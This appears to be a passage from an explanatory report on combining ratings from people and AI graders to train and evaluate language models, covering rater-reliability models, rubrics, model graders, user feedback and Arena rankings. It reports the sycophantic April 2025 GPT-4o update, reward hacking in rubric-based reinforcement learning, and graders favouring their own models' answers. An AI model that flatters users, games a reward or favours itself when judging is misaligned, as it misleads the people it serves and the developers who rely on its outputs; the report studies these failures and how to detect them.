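Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to OpenAI's data on news summaries, in which 15 raters scored summaries from 19 sources on four qualities, giving 6,312 ratings. In the raw averages, the top two AI models had learned by imitating human-written summaries. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above the human-written summaries. Unusually severe raters had scored one of these two models, and one of those raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

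The result is interesting but tentative, and the paper presents it as a proof of concept. No outside evidence showed which ranking was right. The model also had to be fitted separately to each source because a joint version couldn't be estimated. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so the fitting itself could have moved some sources up or down.

The model also needs different groups of raters to score some of the same items. If one group scores only items that nobody else sees, its low scores could reflect either strict raters or weak outputs. The model also corrects for strictness whatever the cause. It would raise the scores of the psychiatrist who marked down answers that didn't identify themselves as AI, even though those scores reflected a considered standard.

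A related correction can be made after a reward model has been trained. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gives each rater a slope and an offset that convert the reward model's score into the score that this person would give. Raters with few ratings have unreliable estimates, so Raj blends each person's own estimate with the average for the pool:

$$\hat\theta_j = \omega_j\,\hat\theta_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\hat\theta^{\text{pool}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

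Here $\tau^2$ measures how much raters truly differ, and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in rater $j$'s own estimate. As rater $j$ rates more items, $V_j$ shrinks and their own record counts for more.

Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For 1,394 raters, the typical prediction error fell from 25.5 points to 23.3. Fitting each person separately, without blending, reduced the error to 23.7. The reward model's accuracy at choosing the better of two answers stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a rater's scale doesn't change which answer scores higher.

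### Reliability in pairwise comparisons

Strictness largely cancels out in a pairwise preference, since the same person judges both answers. Raters still differ in how dependably they pick the better one. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, set out two ways to add this to the Bradley–Terry model, where Δ is the difference between the answers' scores:

$$P = \sigma(\beta_j\Delta) \qquad\text{or}\qquad P = q_j\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q_j)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

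The multiplier $\beta_j$ suits a rater who misses small differences but sees large ones. If $\beta_j$ is 0.5, the rater picks the better answer 56% of the time when the gap is half a point and 95% of the time when it is six points. The probability $q_j$ suits a rater who occasionally misclicks or stops reading. If $q_j$ is 0.9, the rater picks the better answer at most 90% of the time, even on the most obvious pair.

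Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the second form to train a language model, in a loop much like Dawid–Skene's. If the current model gives the rater's chosen answer a probability $m$ of being better, and the rater's estimated reliability is $\eta$, the chance that the label is correct is

$$\frac{m\eta}{m\eta + (1-m)(1-\eta)}$$

When the model gives a rater's chosen answer a 20% chance of being the better one, the label has a 69% chance of being correct if the rater is 90% reliable, and a 27% chance if the rater is 60% reliable. In the second case, training pushes mostly towards the answer the rater rejected. Each rater's reliability estimate then becomes the average of these chances across their labels.

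No two people need to rate the same item, because the model's predictions replace the second rater. This makes the method practical for large pools, but a poor model would produce poor reliability estimates. If the model favoured long, friendly answers, the method would lower its estimate of the physician's reliability each time they chose the correct warning about warfarin. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't see it happen with the instruction-trained models they started from.

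They tested the method on MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, the length-corrected win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for a trained Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. But when they used other data without rater identities and treated all labels as one person's, win rates still rose by 3.3 and 7.0 points with the same training method. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discounting implausible labels, whoever gave them.

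Sparse records are also a problem here. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on emotions, starts every rater with the equivalent of about ten good judgements and two bad ones. It cautions that the resulting reliability comes from the model and is not an independent measure of accuracy.

### When finer scales reward more elaborate methods

Whether elaborate aggregation is worthwhile depends partly on the rating scale. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowd workers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, each answered on an 11-point scale. They aimed to use some workers' answers to predict the spread of answers among 19 others.

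The simple method adjusted the observed spread towards the usual one. The elaborate method was a neural network that learned from earlier questions how each person's answers related to everyone else's. The table shows how many people the network needed to match the simple method.

| Scale | Simple method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 18 people | About 17 |
| 5 points | 18 people | About 10 |
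| 11 points | 18 people | About 8 |

The network has little to exploit on a two-point scale. On a finer scale, it can learn that a 2 from a habitually harsh rater is a good sign. The simple method only counts how many raters scored above or below each point.

The network saves fewer ratings once those used to train it are counted. Kagrecha and colleagues work through a case with 10,000 questions, a five-point scale and a target of predicting which side people favour. The simple method uses 20 ratings per question, or 200,000 in total. The network uses 14 per question plus 20,000 for training, or 160,000 in total. This 20% reduction assumes that the same people answer every question. In a pool of thousands, most people would not rate most of the questions, so the network would need more data and probably a different design.

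### When an informed minority is right

Weighting raters helps when good raters have good track records, but sometimes a developer has no records and most raters are wrong. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed in 2017, handles this case. The developer asks each rater which answer is right and what share of other people will give each answer, then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

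Suppose 65% of raters say that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and 35% say it isn't. Those who think it is safe expect 15% of raters to say "unsafe". Those who know about the bleeding risk also know that many people don't, and expect 25% to say "unsafe". The average prediction for "unsafe" is 0.65 × 15% + 0.35 × 25% = 18.5%. The actual share, 35%, is higher than predicted, so the rule selects "unsafe".

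Suppose 35% of people would call ibuprofen unsafe if it were unsafe, and 10% would if it were safe. Anyone who isn't certain whether it is safe will predict that between 10% and 35% of people will call it unsafe. If the drug is unsafe, the actual share will be 35%, which is above all of those predictions.

This rule depends on raters having a sensible idea of how opinion would look in each case. If 10% of people hold a fringe belief and everyone expects only 5% to hold it, the rule will select the fringe belief. It also needs far more than three raters per item. With 30 raters, the standard error of the 35% is about 9 points, roughly half the gap the rule relies on. The rule also works only for questions that have a right answer. If raters underestimate how many people like a warm tone, it will select warmth as the correct answer only because their prediction was wrong.

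### How weights can silence a minority

The same problem affects every method that uses agreement to measure accuracy. Suppose 100 raters compare pairs of answers. Half of the pairs differ in accuracy and half only in tone. When the answers differ in accuracy, each rater chooses the accurate one 90% of the time. When they differ only in tone, 70 raters choose the blunt answer 90% of the time, and the other 30 choose the warm answer 90% of the time. Dawid–Skene would label the blunt answer correct for nearly every tone pair.

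| Raters | Match the label on accuracy | Match the label on tone | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 who prefer blunt answers | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 30 who prefer warm answers | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0 |

Thirty careful raters now have no influence, even on factual questions, where they are as accurate as everyone else. If more than half of the pairs were about tone, their weight would be negative, and their correct votes on factual questions would count toward the wrong answer.

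Hosseini and colleagues' method can give raters negative weights, so that the votes of a rater who is reliably wrong are reversed instead of discarded. They tested it with simulated experts on robot-control tasks, which have correct answers. They point out that reversing the signs of all the scores and weights together fits the ratings equally well, so the method has to assume that most experts are reliable. That assumption makes the majority right by definition when the method is applied to matters of taste.

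Cao and colleagues assume one true preference behind each label. Applying their method to MultiPref, they found a large group of apparently reliable raters and a smaller group with low estimated reliability. Some people in the smaller group may have been careless and others may have wanted something different from a chatbot, but the estimates can't distinguish between them.

As with gold items, developers can reduce the damage by estimating reliability and applying the weights only on factual questions. For matters of taste, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting raters by how consistent their own answers are, including when the wording of a question changes. Someone who always prefers the warm answer would then keep full weight, while someone who chooses at random would lose it.

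### Keeping the full distribution

A developer can also train the reward model on the share of raters who preferred each answer, instead of picking one winner. If 70% prefer the blunt answer, the training loss is lowest when the blunt answer's score is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 points higher, the gap at which the model predicts a 70% preference. If the only label is "blunt", the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, and the training data omits the 30% who preferred the other answer.

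Storing the distribution lets a developer try different rules later, such as reporting results for each group of users or favouring answers accepted by groups that usually disagree. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that the main difficulty is deciding whether to estimate an average preference, the preferences of a subgroup or those of each individual, a choice that more data can't settle.

Checks for careless work matter as much as before, because if a fifth of the raters clicked at random, a true 70–30 split would appear as 66–34. Estimating the distribution of ratings also requires more than the usual three raters per item.

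Even a very large number of pairwise votes can hide how opinion is divided. Suppose half of the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, exactly as it would if everyone chose at random. If each rater compares only one pair, a developer can't tell a divided population from an indifferent one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying such hidden groups requires rankings of at least three answers. In this example, full rankings would show that all raters put B second, which might make B the best answer to send to everyone.

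## Extending expert judgement with written criteria and model graders

Weighting votes gets more out of each rating, but a person still has to rate every item. With a rubric, a few experts can cover far more. They decide once what a good answer to a question should contain and how many points each part is worth. A model grader, which is an AI model standing in for a human rater, then applies that decision to as many answers as the developer likes:

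1. An expert writes a question, works out a good answer and lists the criteria, with points for each.
2. A second expert in the same field checks the list.
3. The model grader marks each criterion as met or unmet for every answer.
4. Experts grade a sample of the same answers independently, and the developer compares their verdicts with the grader's.
5. The developer adds up the points and reports the total as a benchmark score, or uses it in reinforcement learning in place of a reward model's score.

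Google DeepMind's benchmark *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) has 200 professional tasks, such as turning blueprints or radiographs into a report, and 14,284 criteria. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, including preparing the files and solving it. At $86 an hour, the whole benchmark would cost between $52,000 and $138,000, not counting a second expert's review. Testing another model then takes almost no expert time, whereas GDPval's expert comparisons would cost at least $170,000 for every new model.

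### A rubric for the warfarin question

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from real cases on online medical forums, gives each criterion a weight between −10 and 10. Negative weights are penalties. The score is

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}\right)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the answer does what the criterion describes and 0 otherwise. "Clip" means that scores below zero become zero.

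The next table applies this to the two answers about ibuprofen and warfarin. Suppose the friendly answer, B, also includes some useful advice.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | +10 | Yes | No |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | No | Yes |
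| Asks which other medicines the user takes | +3 | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges that the headache is unpleasant | +2 | No | Yes |
| Claims that a normal dose with food will do no harm | −10 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 15/25 = 60% | 5/25 = 20% |

Without the penalty, B would also score 60%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness of adding up points, which lets an answer miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones. One remedy is to combine criteria that must all hold into a single item. If the first two criteria became one 15-point item, B would score only 40% even without the penalty.

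The floor at zero causes a different problem in training. An answer that contains only the false claim scores zero, and so does an empty answer, so training does not push the model toward the empty answer, which is harmless.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubrics of 7 to 20 items to train models on medical and scientific questions. Few human-written rubrics existed, so AI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. The paper also tried showing the grader the whole list and asking for one overall score, which lets the grader decide how to weigh the criteria.

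Model graders are cheap enough to use throughout training. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 320 prompts, each with an average of seven expert-curated criteria. The grading cost about $12 in total, less than the $14 cost of a single expert comparison. The average score on separate prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the true gain may be smaller because *Autorubric* also used those prompts to choose which version of the model to keep. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some factual criteria remained unmet.

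### Why narrow criteria raise agreement

Singh and colleagues had three experts independently grade one piece of AI work from each of 50 tasks. Any two of them agreed on 99.8% of criteria, though the study covered only the more heavily weighted ones. If their errors were independent, each expert made about one error per thousand verdicts. That rate is remarkably low for checking by hand, and other projects are unlikely to match it. The criteria helped because they stated the expected value, tolerance or format, leaving little to interpret.

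Clinicians agree much less when they judge broad qualities. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) analysed clinicians' comparisons of pairs of AI answers to difficult invented cases, keeping only the pairs on which every clinician had chosen the same overall verdict. Even on those pairs, the clinicians' agreement (kappa) was 0.51 on which answer was clinically sounder and 0.31 on which was safer.

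Some of this contrast comes from the subject, since checking a number in a spreadsheet is easier than weighing medical advice. Written criteria also don't ensure agreement by themselves. HealthBench physicians had them and still often disagreed, perhaps because the benchmark's consensus criteria are general enough to apply to thousands of conversations. Physicians have to work out what each criterion means for the particular patient.

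How far to divide a criterion is less clear. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) told its experts to split any criterion that joined conditions with "and", so that each verdict was a clear pass or fail. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues for stopping at the smallest meaningful unit, because splitting further can give partial credit to answers that are confidently wrong. For example, "suggests paracetamol" and "gives a safe dose" are easy to judge separately, but an answer that recommends three times the safe dose of paracetamol would then earn half the points. For advice like this, the combined criterion is better, even if raters agree on it slightly less often.

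### What a checklist misses

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) graded AI answers to 615 business school questions. They caution that rubric scoring generally doesn't check for false or unsupported claims that fall outside the rubric's criteria. If the warfarin rubric had no criterion about aspirin, an answer could recommend aspirin without losing a point, even though aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding.

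Training makes such gaps more serious because the model learns to exploit them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* gives the example of a user who asks for help to "improve my Spanish". A rubric based only on the literal request rewards lists of beginner vocabulary, even if the context shows that the user is well past that stage. The paper's rubric writers therefore read several model answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before they write criteria.

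*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates flaws in the rubric from grader error. Strong AI judges compared a trained model's answers with those of its starting version. The trained model won when the judges applied the rubric and lost when similar judges worked without it. Its answers covered more of the listed points but were wordier, less relevant and less factually precise. A better grader would not have fixed this, because the rubric rewarded coverage more directly than it penalised those faults. Since the judges without a rubric were also AI models, it would be worth repeating the comparison with experts. A developer can do this during training by having experts compare a few dozen answers from each version without seeing the rubric. If the rubric score rises while the experts increasingly prefer the old version, more training will probably make the answers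 worse.

Partial credit can also make answers look more complete than they are. The best model in Patel and colleagues' main comparison earned 88.4% of the available points but met every criterion on only 49.6% of questions. But requiring a perfect score isn't a good general solution, because grader errors add up over long rubrics. The MKA grader wrongly fails about 2.1% of the criteria that experts pass. If those errors were independent, flawless work graded on 71 criteria would get a perfect score only 22% of the time. Singh and colleagues avoid all-or-nothing scores for this reason. A developer could apply the all-or-nothing rule only to the two or three criteria that matter most.

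### How model graders compare with experts

The first two rows of the next table give percent agreement. The other two give macro-F1.

| Study | What the grader judges | Grader with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which of two pieces of work is better | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Singh and colleagues | Narrow, mostly factual criteria | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | HealthBench's general criteria | 0.698 | 0.672 |
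| Yan and colleagues | Criteria for one medical case | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Model graders, like experts, do best on criteria with an objective answer. GDPval's grader, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with each other, with a gap of about five percentage points, but its developers don't consider it a full substitute for experts. It agreed with experts less on work from capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. To avoid giving their own company's Gemini this advantage, Singh and colleagues graded with an OpenAI model.

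The MKA grader also errs towards leniency, passing 7.1% of the criteria that experts fail. Work that truly meets 50% of its criteria would score about 52.5%, and work that meets 90% would score about 89%. This shrinks every gap between models by around 9%, which does not change their ranking if the grader's error rates are the same for each model.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether a rubric improves the grader. With case-specific criteria, the grader's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores. An AI judge without criteria had a correlation of 0.26, tended to score too high and missed some dangerous omissions. The rubric plausibly helps, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The test had two physicians and 50 cases, which puts the rubric grader's correlation somewhere between 0.31 and 0.71. The physicians also worked from the same criteria as the rubric grader, which gave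 it an advantage over the judge without them.

A newer or better-known model isn't always a better grader. On 576 pairs where clinicians agreed about the overall result, Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, matched them 77% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched them 66% of the time. Neither model used extended reasoning, and the order might have been different if they had.

### Why matching experts doesn't make a grader right

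Gemma-4-31B agreed with HealthBench physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. A grader can achieve this just by predicting the majority opinion, so the result doesn't show that it grades better than physicians. Suppose that on every criterion, 80% of physicians hold one view and 20% the other. Two randomly chosen physicians would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a grader that always gives the majority view would agree with a randomly chosen physician 80% of the time. If most physicians wrongly thought that ibuprofen was safe with warfarin, this grader would repeat the mistake on every answer and still agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another.

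Matching experts means even less when the experts barely agree with one another. Gemma agreed with the clinicians on which answer was safer about as much as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.311 versus 0.306). The grader has reached the human level on this question, but a developer still shouldn't rely on it to decide which answer is safe.

Good agreement on one kind of criterion may not carry over to another. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two models grade the same answers against HealthBench's full list of criteria. Gemma gave them 59.9%, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family gave them 69.3%. OpenAI had published a score of 53.0% for the same answering model at the same reasoning setting, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Gemma was therefore more lenient than GPT-4.1 overall, but it was stricter on the consensus criteria, giving 84.2% where GPT-4.1 gave 90.6%. Since the physicians'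 labels cover only the consensus criteria, they can't show which grader is right about the rest. Subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't make the scores comparable, so developers should compare models only under the same grader.

To check a grader's accuracy, a developer needs answers with known faults. A pharmacist could take 100 sound answers, insert one dangerous error into each and count how many errors the grader misses. This also tests for the bias in Jha's study, where AI judges agreed with crowd workers more often than with experts.

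### Sending experts the items where they matter most

If a model handles easy items well, expert time should go to the rest. In preference labelling, the idea goes back to *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), which divided comparisons between people and AI models. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to label everything and a second to estimate the chance that each label is wrong. People then review the most suspect labels until the budget runs out.

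Suppose a model labels 10,000 items and gets 1,500 wrong, and experts can review 1,000. If they review a random sample, they will find about 150 errors, and correcting those will raise accuracy from 85% to 86.5%. If they instead review 1,000 items flagged as likely errors, and half are wrong, correcting those 500 will raise accuracy to 90%.

Lin and colleagues found that models trained on such labels usually came within 2% of models trained on fully human labels, with up to 90% less human work. Using a different model as the critic generally worked best, though a model checking its own labels was often nearly as good. The tasks were fairly simple, such as naming the object in a photo or detecting irony, and the models date from 2024. The researchers also treated the human labels as correct, so they couldn't detect human errors.

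Routing fails when both models are confidently wrong, because the item never reaches an expert. A developer should therefore send experts a random sample of the unflagged items too. That sample can also correct the grader's average:

$$\hat p = \bar g_{\text{all}} + \overline{(e-g)}_{\text{sample}}$$

Here $\bar g_{\text{all}}$ is the grader's pass rate on all items, and the second term is the average difference between the expert's verdict $e$ and the grader's verdict $g$ on the sample. Suppose the grader passes 72% of 10,000 answers. Experts check 400 at random and find that the grader wrongly passed 8% of them and wrongly failed 2%. The corrected pass rate is 72 − 8 + 2 = 66%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Without the grader, experts would have to check more than 850 answers for the same precision.

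The formula requires a random sample of items for experts to check. If they check suspicious items more often, each correction must be weighted by the inverse of that item's chance of review. Otherwise, the formula will make the grader look worse than it is.

In *Labels or Preferences*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study a related choice between expensive correct answers and cheap preferences. Two AI models each propose an answer, and a person can either say which is closer to correct or work out the correct answer. If a correct answer costs as much as ten preferences, a budget of 1,000 units buys 100 correct answers, or 50 correct answers and 500 preferences. They prove that a developer who buys almost no correct answers can't get a reliable estimate, however many preferences it adds, because a preference doesn't reveal whether either proposal is good. If the developer does buy some correct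 answers, adding preferences is worthwhile when they provide enough information for their price.

Their method beat simpler ways of spending the budget in a study of politeness in online requests. However, they calculated the preferences from existing human scores instead of asking people to choose. Real raters would make mistakes, so their preferences would be less valuable.

### AI help for human raters

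A model can also help experts by pointing out possible mistakes. The vendor Scale describes a system for checking doctorate-level answers, in which two models solve the problem separately and debate if they disagree with each other or with the expert. A third model then decides whether the expert's answer is right. On Scale's own data, the system caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. But across Scale's tests, the debate also wrongly flagged correct answers more often, by an average of 29 percentage points.

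Those false alarms matter more in ordinary work than in Scale's tests, where half of the answers were wrong. If nine answers in a batch of 100 are wrong, the debate would flag about seven of them. If it also flagged 30% of the correct answers, it would raise 27 false alarms. An expert who checked every flag would benefit, but one who accepted every flag without checking would spoil more answers than they fixed.

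Scale also turned the system into a live assistant that gives hints without revealing the answer. Only 15% of contributors engaged with it, but 87% of those changed a wrong answer to a right one. That is about 13% of all contributors, a useful gain if the figures hold up. However, Scale sells this kind of data, had no comparison group, and doesn't report how many people changed a right answer to a wrong one. Skywork-Reward-V2 found a smaller benefit in preference labelling, where people matched trusted labels on 87% of objective items with AI tools and 81% without them.

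None of these figures measure over-reliance, so a developer has to test for it. The developer can record each rater's answer before showing the model's critique, include some deliberately wrong critiques on gold items, and count how often raters follow them. Showing the same critique to every rater also makes their errors more alike, so each extra rater adds less information. Showing it to only one rater per item can limit this.

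### When the rubric is wrong

HealthBench's consensus criteria apply to an average of 868 cases each, so a badly worded criterion could affect hundreds of labels, while a physician who misjudges one answer affects only one. Adding graders wouldn't help, because they would all apply the same faulty criterion.

Small error rates in written criteria also add up. In Yan and colleagues' study, an AI model wrote criteria from physicians' advice, and two other physicians checked them. One rejected 4% of the criteria and the other 9%. At those rates, with six criteria per case and independent errors, 22% to 43% of cases would contain at least one bad criterion. Training can improve model-written rubrics, but it may introduce other faults. In *C2* (2026), it cut the share of ambiguous rubrics from 33.8% to 5.0%, while the share with overly strict requirements rose from 12.5% to 18.8%.

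Experts can get the weights wrong even when every criterion is sound. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, check weights with a measure from 1975 called the content validity ratio. A panel of $N$ experts votes on whether each criterion is essential, and if $n$ of them say yes, the ratio is

$$CVR = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

If four of five physicians call the bleeding warning essential and only one says the same about sympathy for the headache, their ratios are 0.6 and −0.6, so the warning should carry more points. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more points to less essential criteria.

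That result is a reason to check weights, but the exact figure is uncertain because the panel was five expert personas played by GPT-5.5. When the personas disagreed with the human experts who wrote the rubrics, the personas may have been wrong. Asking a model to find a rubric's faults directly isn't dependable either, since another model in the study recognised sound rubrics as sound only 18% of the time. A developer could have five real experts vote on the criteria, which would take minutes per rubric, and then rank a few answers without the rubric. If the rubric puts those answers in a very different order, its writers should find out why before using it at scale.

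An error in a rubric is cheaper to fix than thousands of bad human ratings. The developer can correct the criterion and run the grader again on the stored answers, perhaps for a few dollars. If a model has already been trained using the faulty rubric, though, the developer will also have to retrain it or go back to an earlier version.

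## Feedback from users and public voting

Experts still have to write the criteria for a model grader, whereas ordinary users give feedback without expert help. They do it for free, on questions they care about. But a developer can't train these users and has few ways to test them.

A large crowd judges well when its members know something about the question, judge independently, and make errors that vary enough to cancel out, and when the rule for combining their judgements suits the purpose. The table compares two common kinds of feedback against these four conditions.

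| Condition | Thumbs up or down in a chatbot | Blind votes between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Some knowledge | Users know whether an answer helped, but often not whether it is true | The same |
| Independence | Good, because users don't see other people's ratings | Good, if each person votes before seeing the models' names or other votes |
| Varied errors | Poor, because many people like hearing that they are right | Poor, because many voters like the same styles |
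| A suitable rule | Depends on how much weight the developer gives the ratings | Good for one overall ranking, worse if groups of users want different things |

### When people can see one another's votes

In 2011 Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when judgements stop being independent. They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or no information about the others' estimates.

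When students saw others' estimates, their own estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the groups' collective estimates didn't improve. Suppose two people guess 80 and 130 when the right answer is 100, so their average is 105. If they see each other's guesses and change their own to 104 and 106, the average is still 105, but the guesses now look reliable and their range no longer includes the right answer.

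Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published a larger experiment in 2013. Over five months, on a news site that showed each comment's score, they randomly gave 4,049 of 101,281 comments an extra upvote and 1,942 an extra downvote. The extra upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it and raised its final score by 25% on average. Extra downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. A comment's 500 upvotes therefore represent fewer than 500 independent judgements.

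Hiding scores until people have voted prevents this. Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, faced this problem when it began ranking video models in August 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, people voted in a shared Discord chat that revealed the models' names after two votes, so Arena counted only the votes cast before the names appeared. In March 2026 it restricted voting to the person who wrote the prompt. This keeps votes independent, but with one vote per item, nobody can measure how often two voters would agree.

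### Why millions of votes can still be wrong

People who vote in private can still make the same mistake. If all voters share a bias $b$ and their individual errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the average of $N$ votes is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

More votes shrink only the second term, much as extra raters add little when their errors are correlated.

Suppose two models give equally good answers, but users choose one of them 53% of the time because it flatters them. After 100 votes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. After a million votes, the margin is 0.1 points and chance can't explain the flattering model's lead, but the lead still reflects users' taste for flattery rather than better answers.

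Voters' standards can also shift together. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share who said "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

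Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. This increase in harshness remained after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. The most likely explanation is that better models had raised people's expectations.

A thumbs-down rate would probably drift in the same way, and a developer could mistake pickier users for a worse product. To check for this, the developer can keep showing users an old, unchanged model. If thumbs-downs rise by eight points for both the old and current models, the users have probably changed. When Chen and colleagues corrected each model's results using votes on other unchanged models, the average rise shrank from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction works because the drift affected nearly all models alike. It can't remove the effect of users' taste for flattery,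 because that benefits some models more than others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

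OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

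Changing the weight given to each feedback signal can reverse which answers training rewards. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the primary signal but two points higher on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the user ratings have 10% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.7 points lower overall. If they have 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training makes flattery more common. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

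Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable test results and decided to launch.

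The user trial was a poor check on the thumbs data because both had the same bias. People who give flattery a thumbs-up will probably also prefer a flattering model in a trial. A few expert testers with different biases were more informative than thousands of extra users would have been.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good.

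It is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it published no experiment that removed one change at a time. OpenAI still considers the buttons useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A cautious developer could use thumbs-downs to find answers for experts to examine, and avoid directly rewarding answers for getting a thumbs-up.

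### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena shows a visitor two answers from unnamed models, and reveals the names after the vote. It then fits scores to all the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The scores follow the convention used in chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}$$

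A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes, but a 10-point lead means only 51.4%.

A single ranking assumes that voters broadly want the same thing. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) divided Arena votes from April to July 2025 by prompt language and found pairs of models whose order reversed between languages. Some reversals may be due to chance, because dividing the votes leaves fewer for each comparison.

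First place can also depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for small sets of results whose removal would change the leader.

| Ranking | Results removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
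| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In two Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those two votes moved that version past another version of GPT-4 into first place.

This result is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers looked for the most influential votes. Losing two random votes would almost never matter. The top two models were also nearly level, so readers should have treated them as tied. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench rankings are harder to change because the benchmark has expert raters and carefully designed questions. But it also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them, making their order more stable.

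Deliberate manipulation is a more serious concern. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million were enough to significantly change the top rankings. Sites can defend against this by verifying users, limiting how often each person votes and looking for suspicious patterns.

### Entering many models and publishing the best

Honest votes can also produce a misleading ranking if developers choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources of Arena data covering two million votes and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unreleased models under anonymous labels and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 such models before releasing Llama 4.

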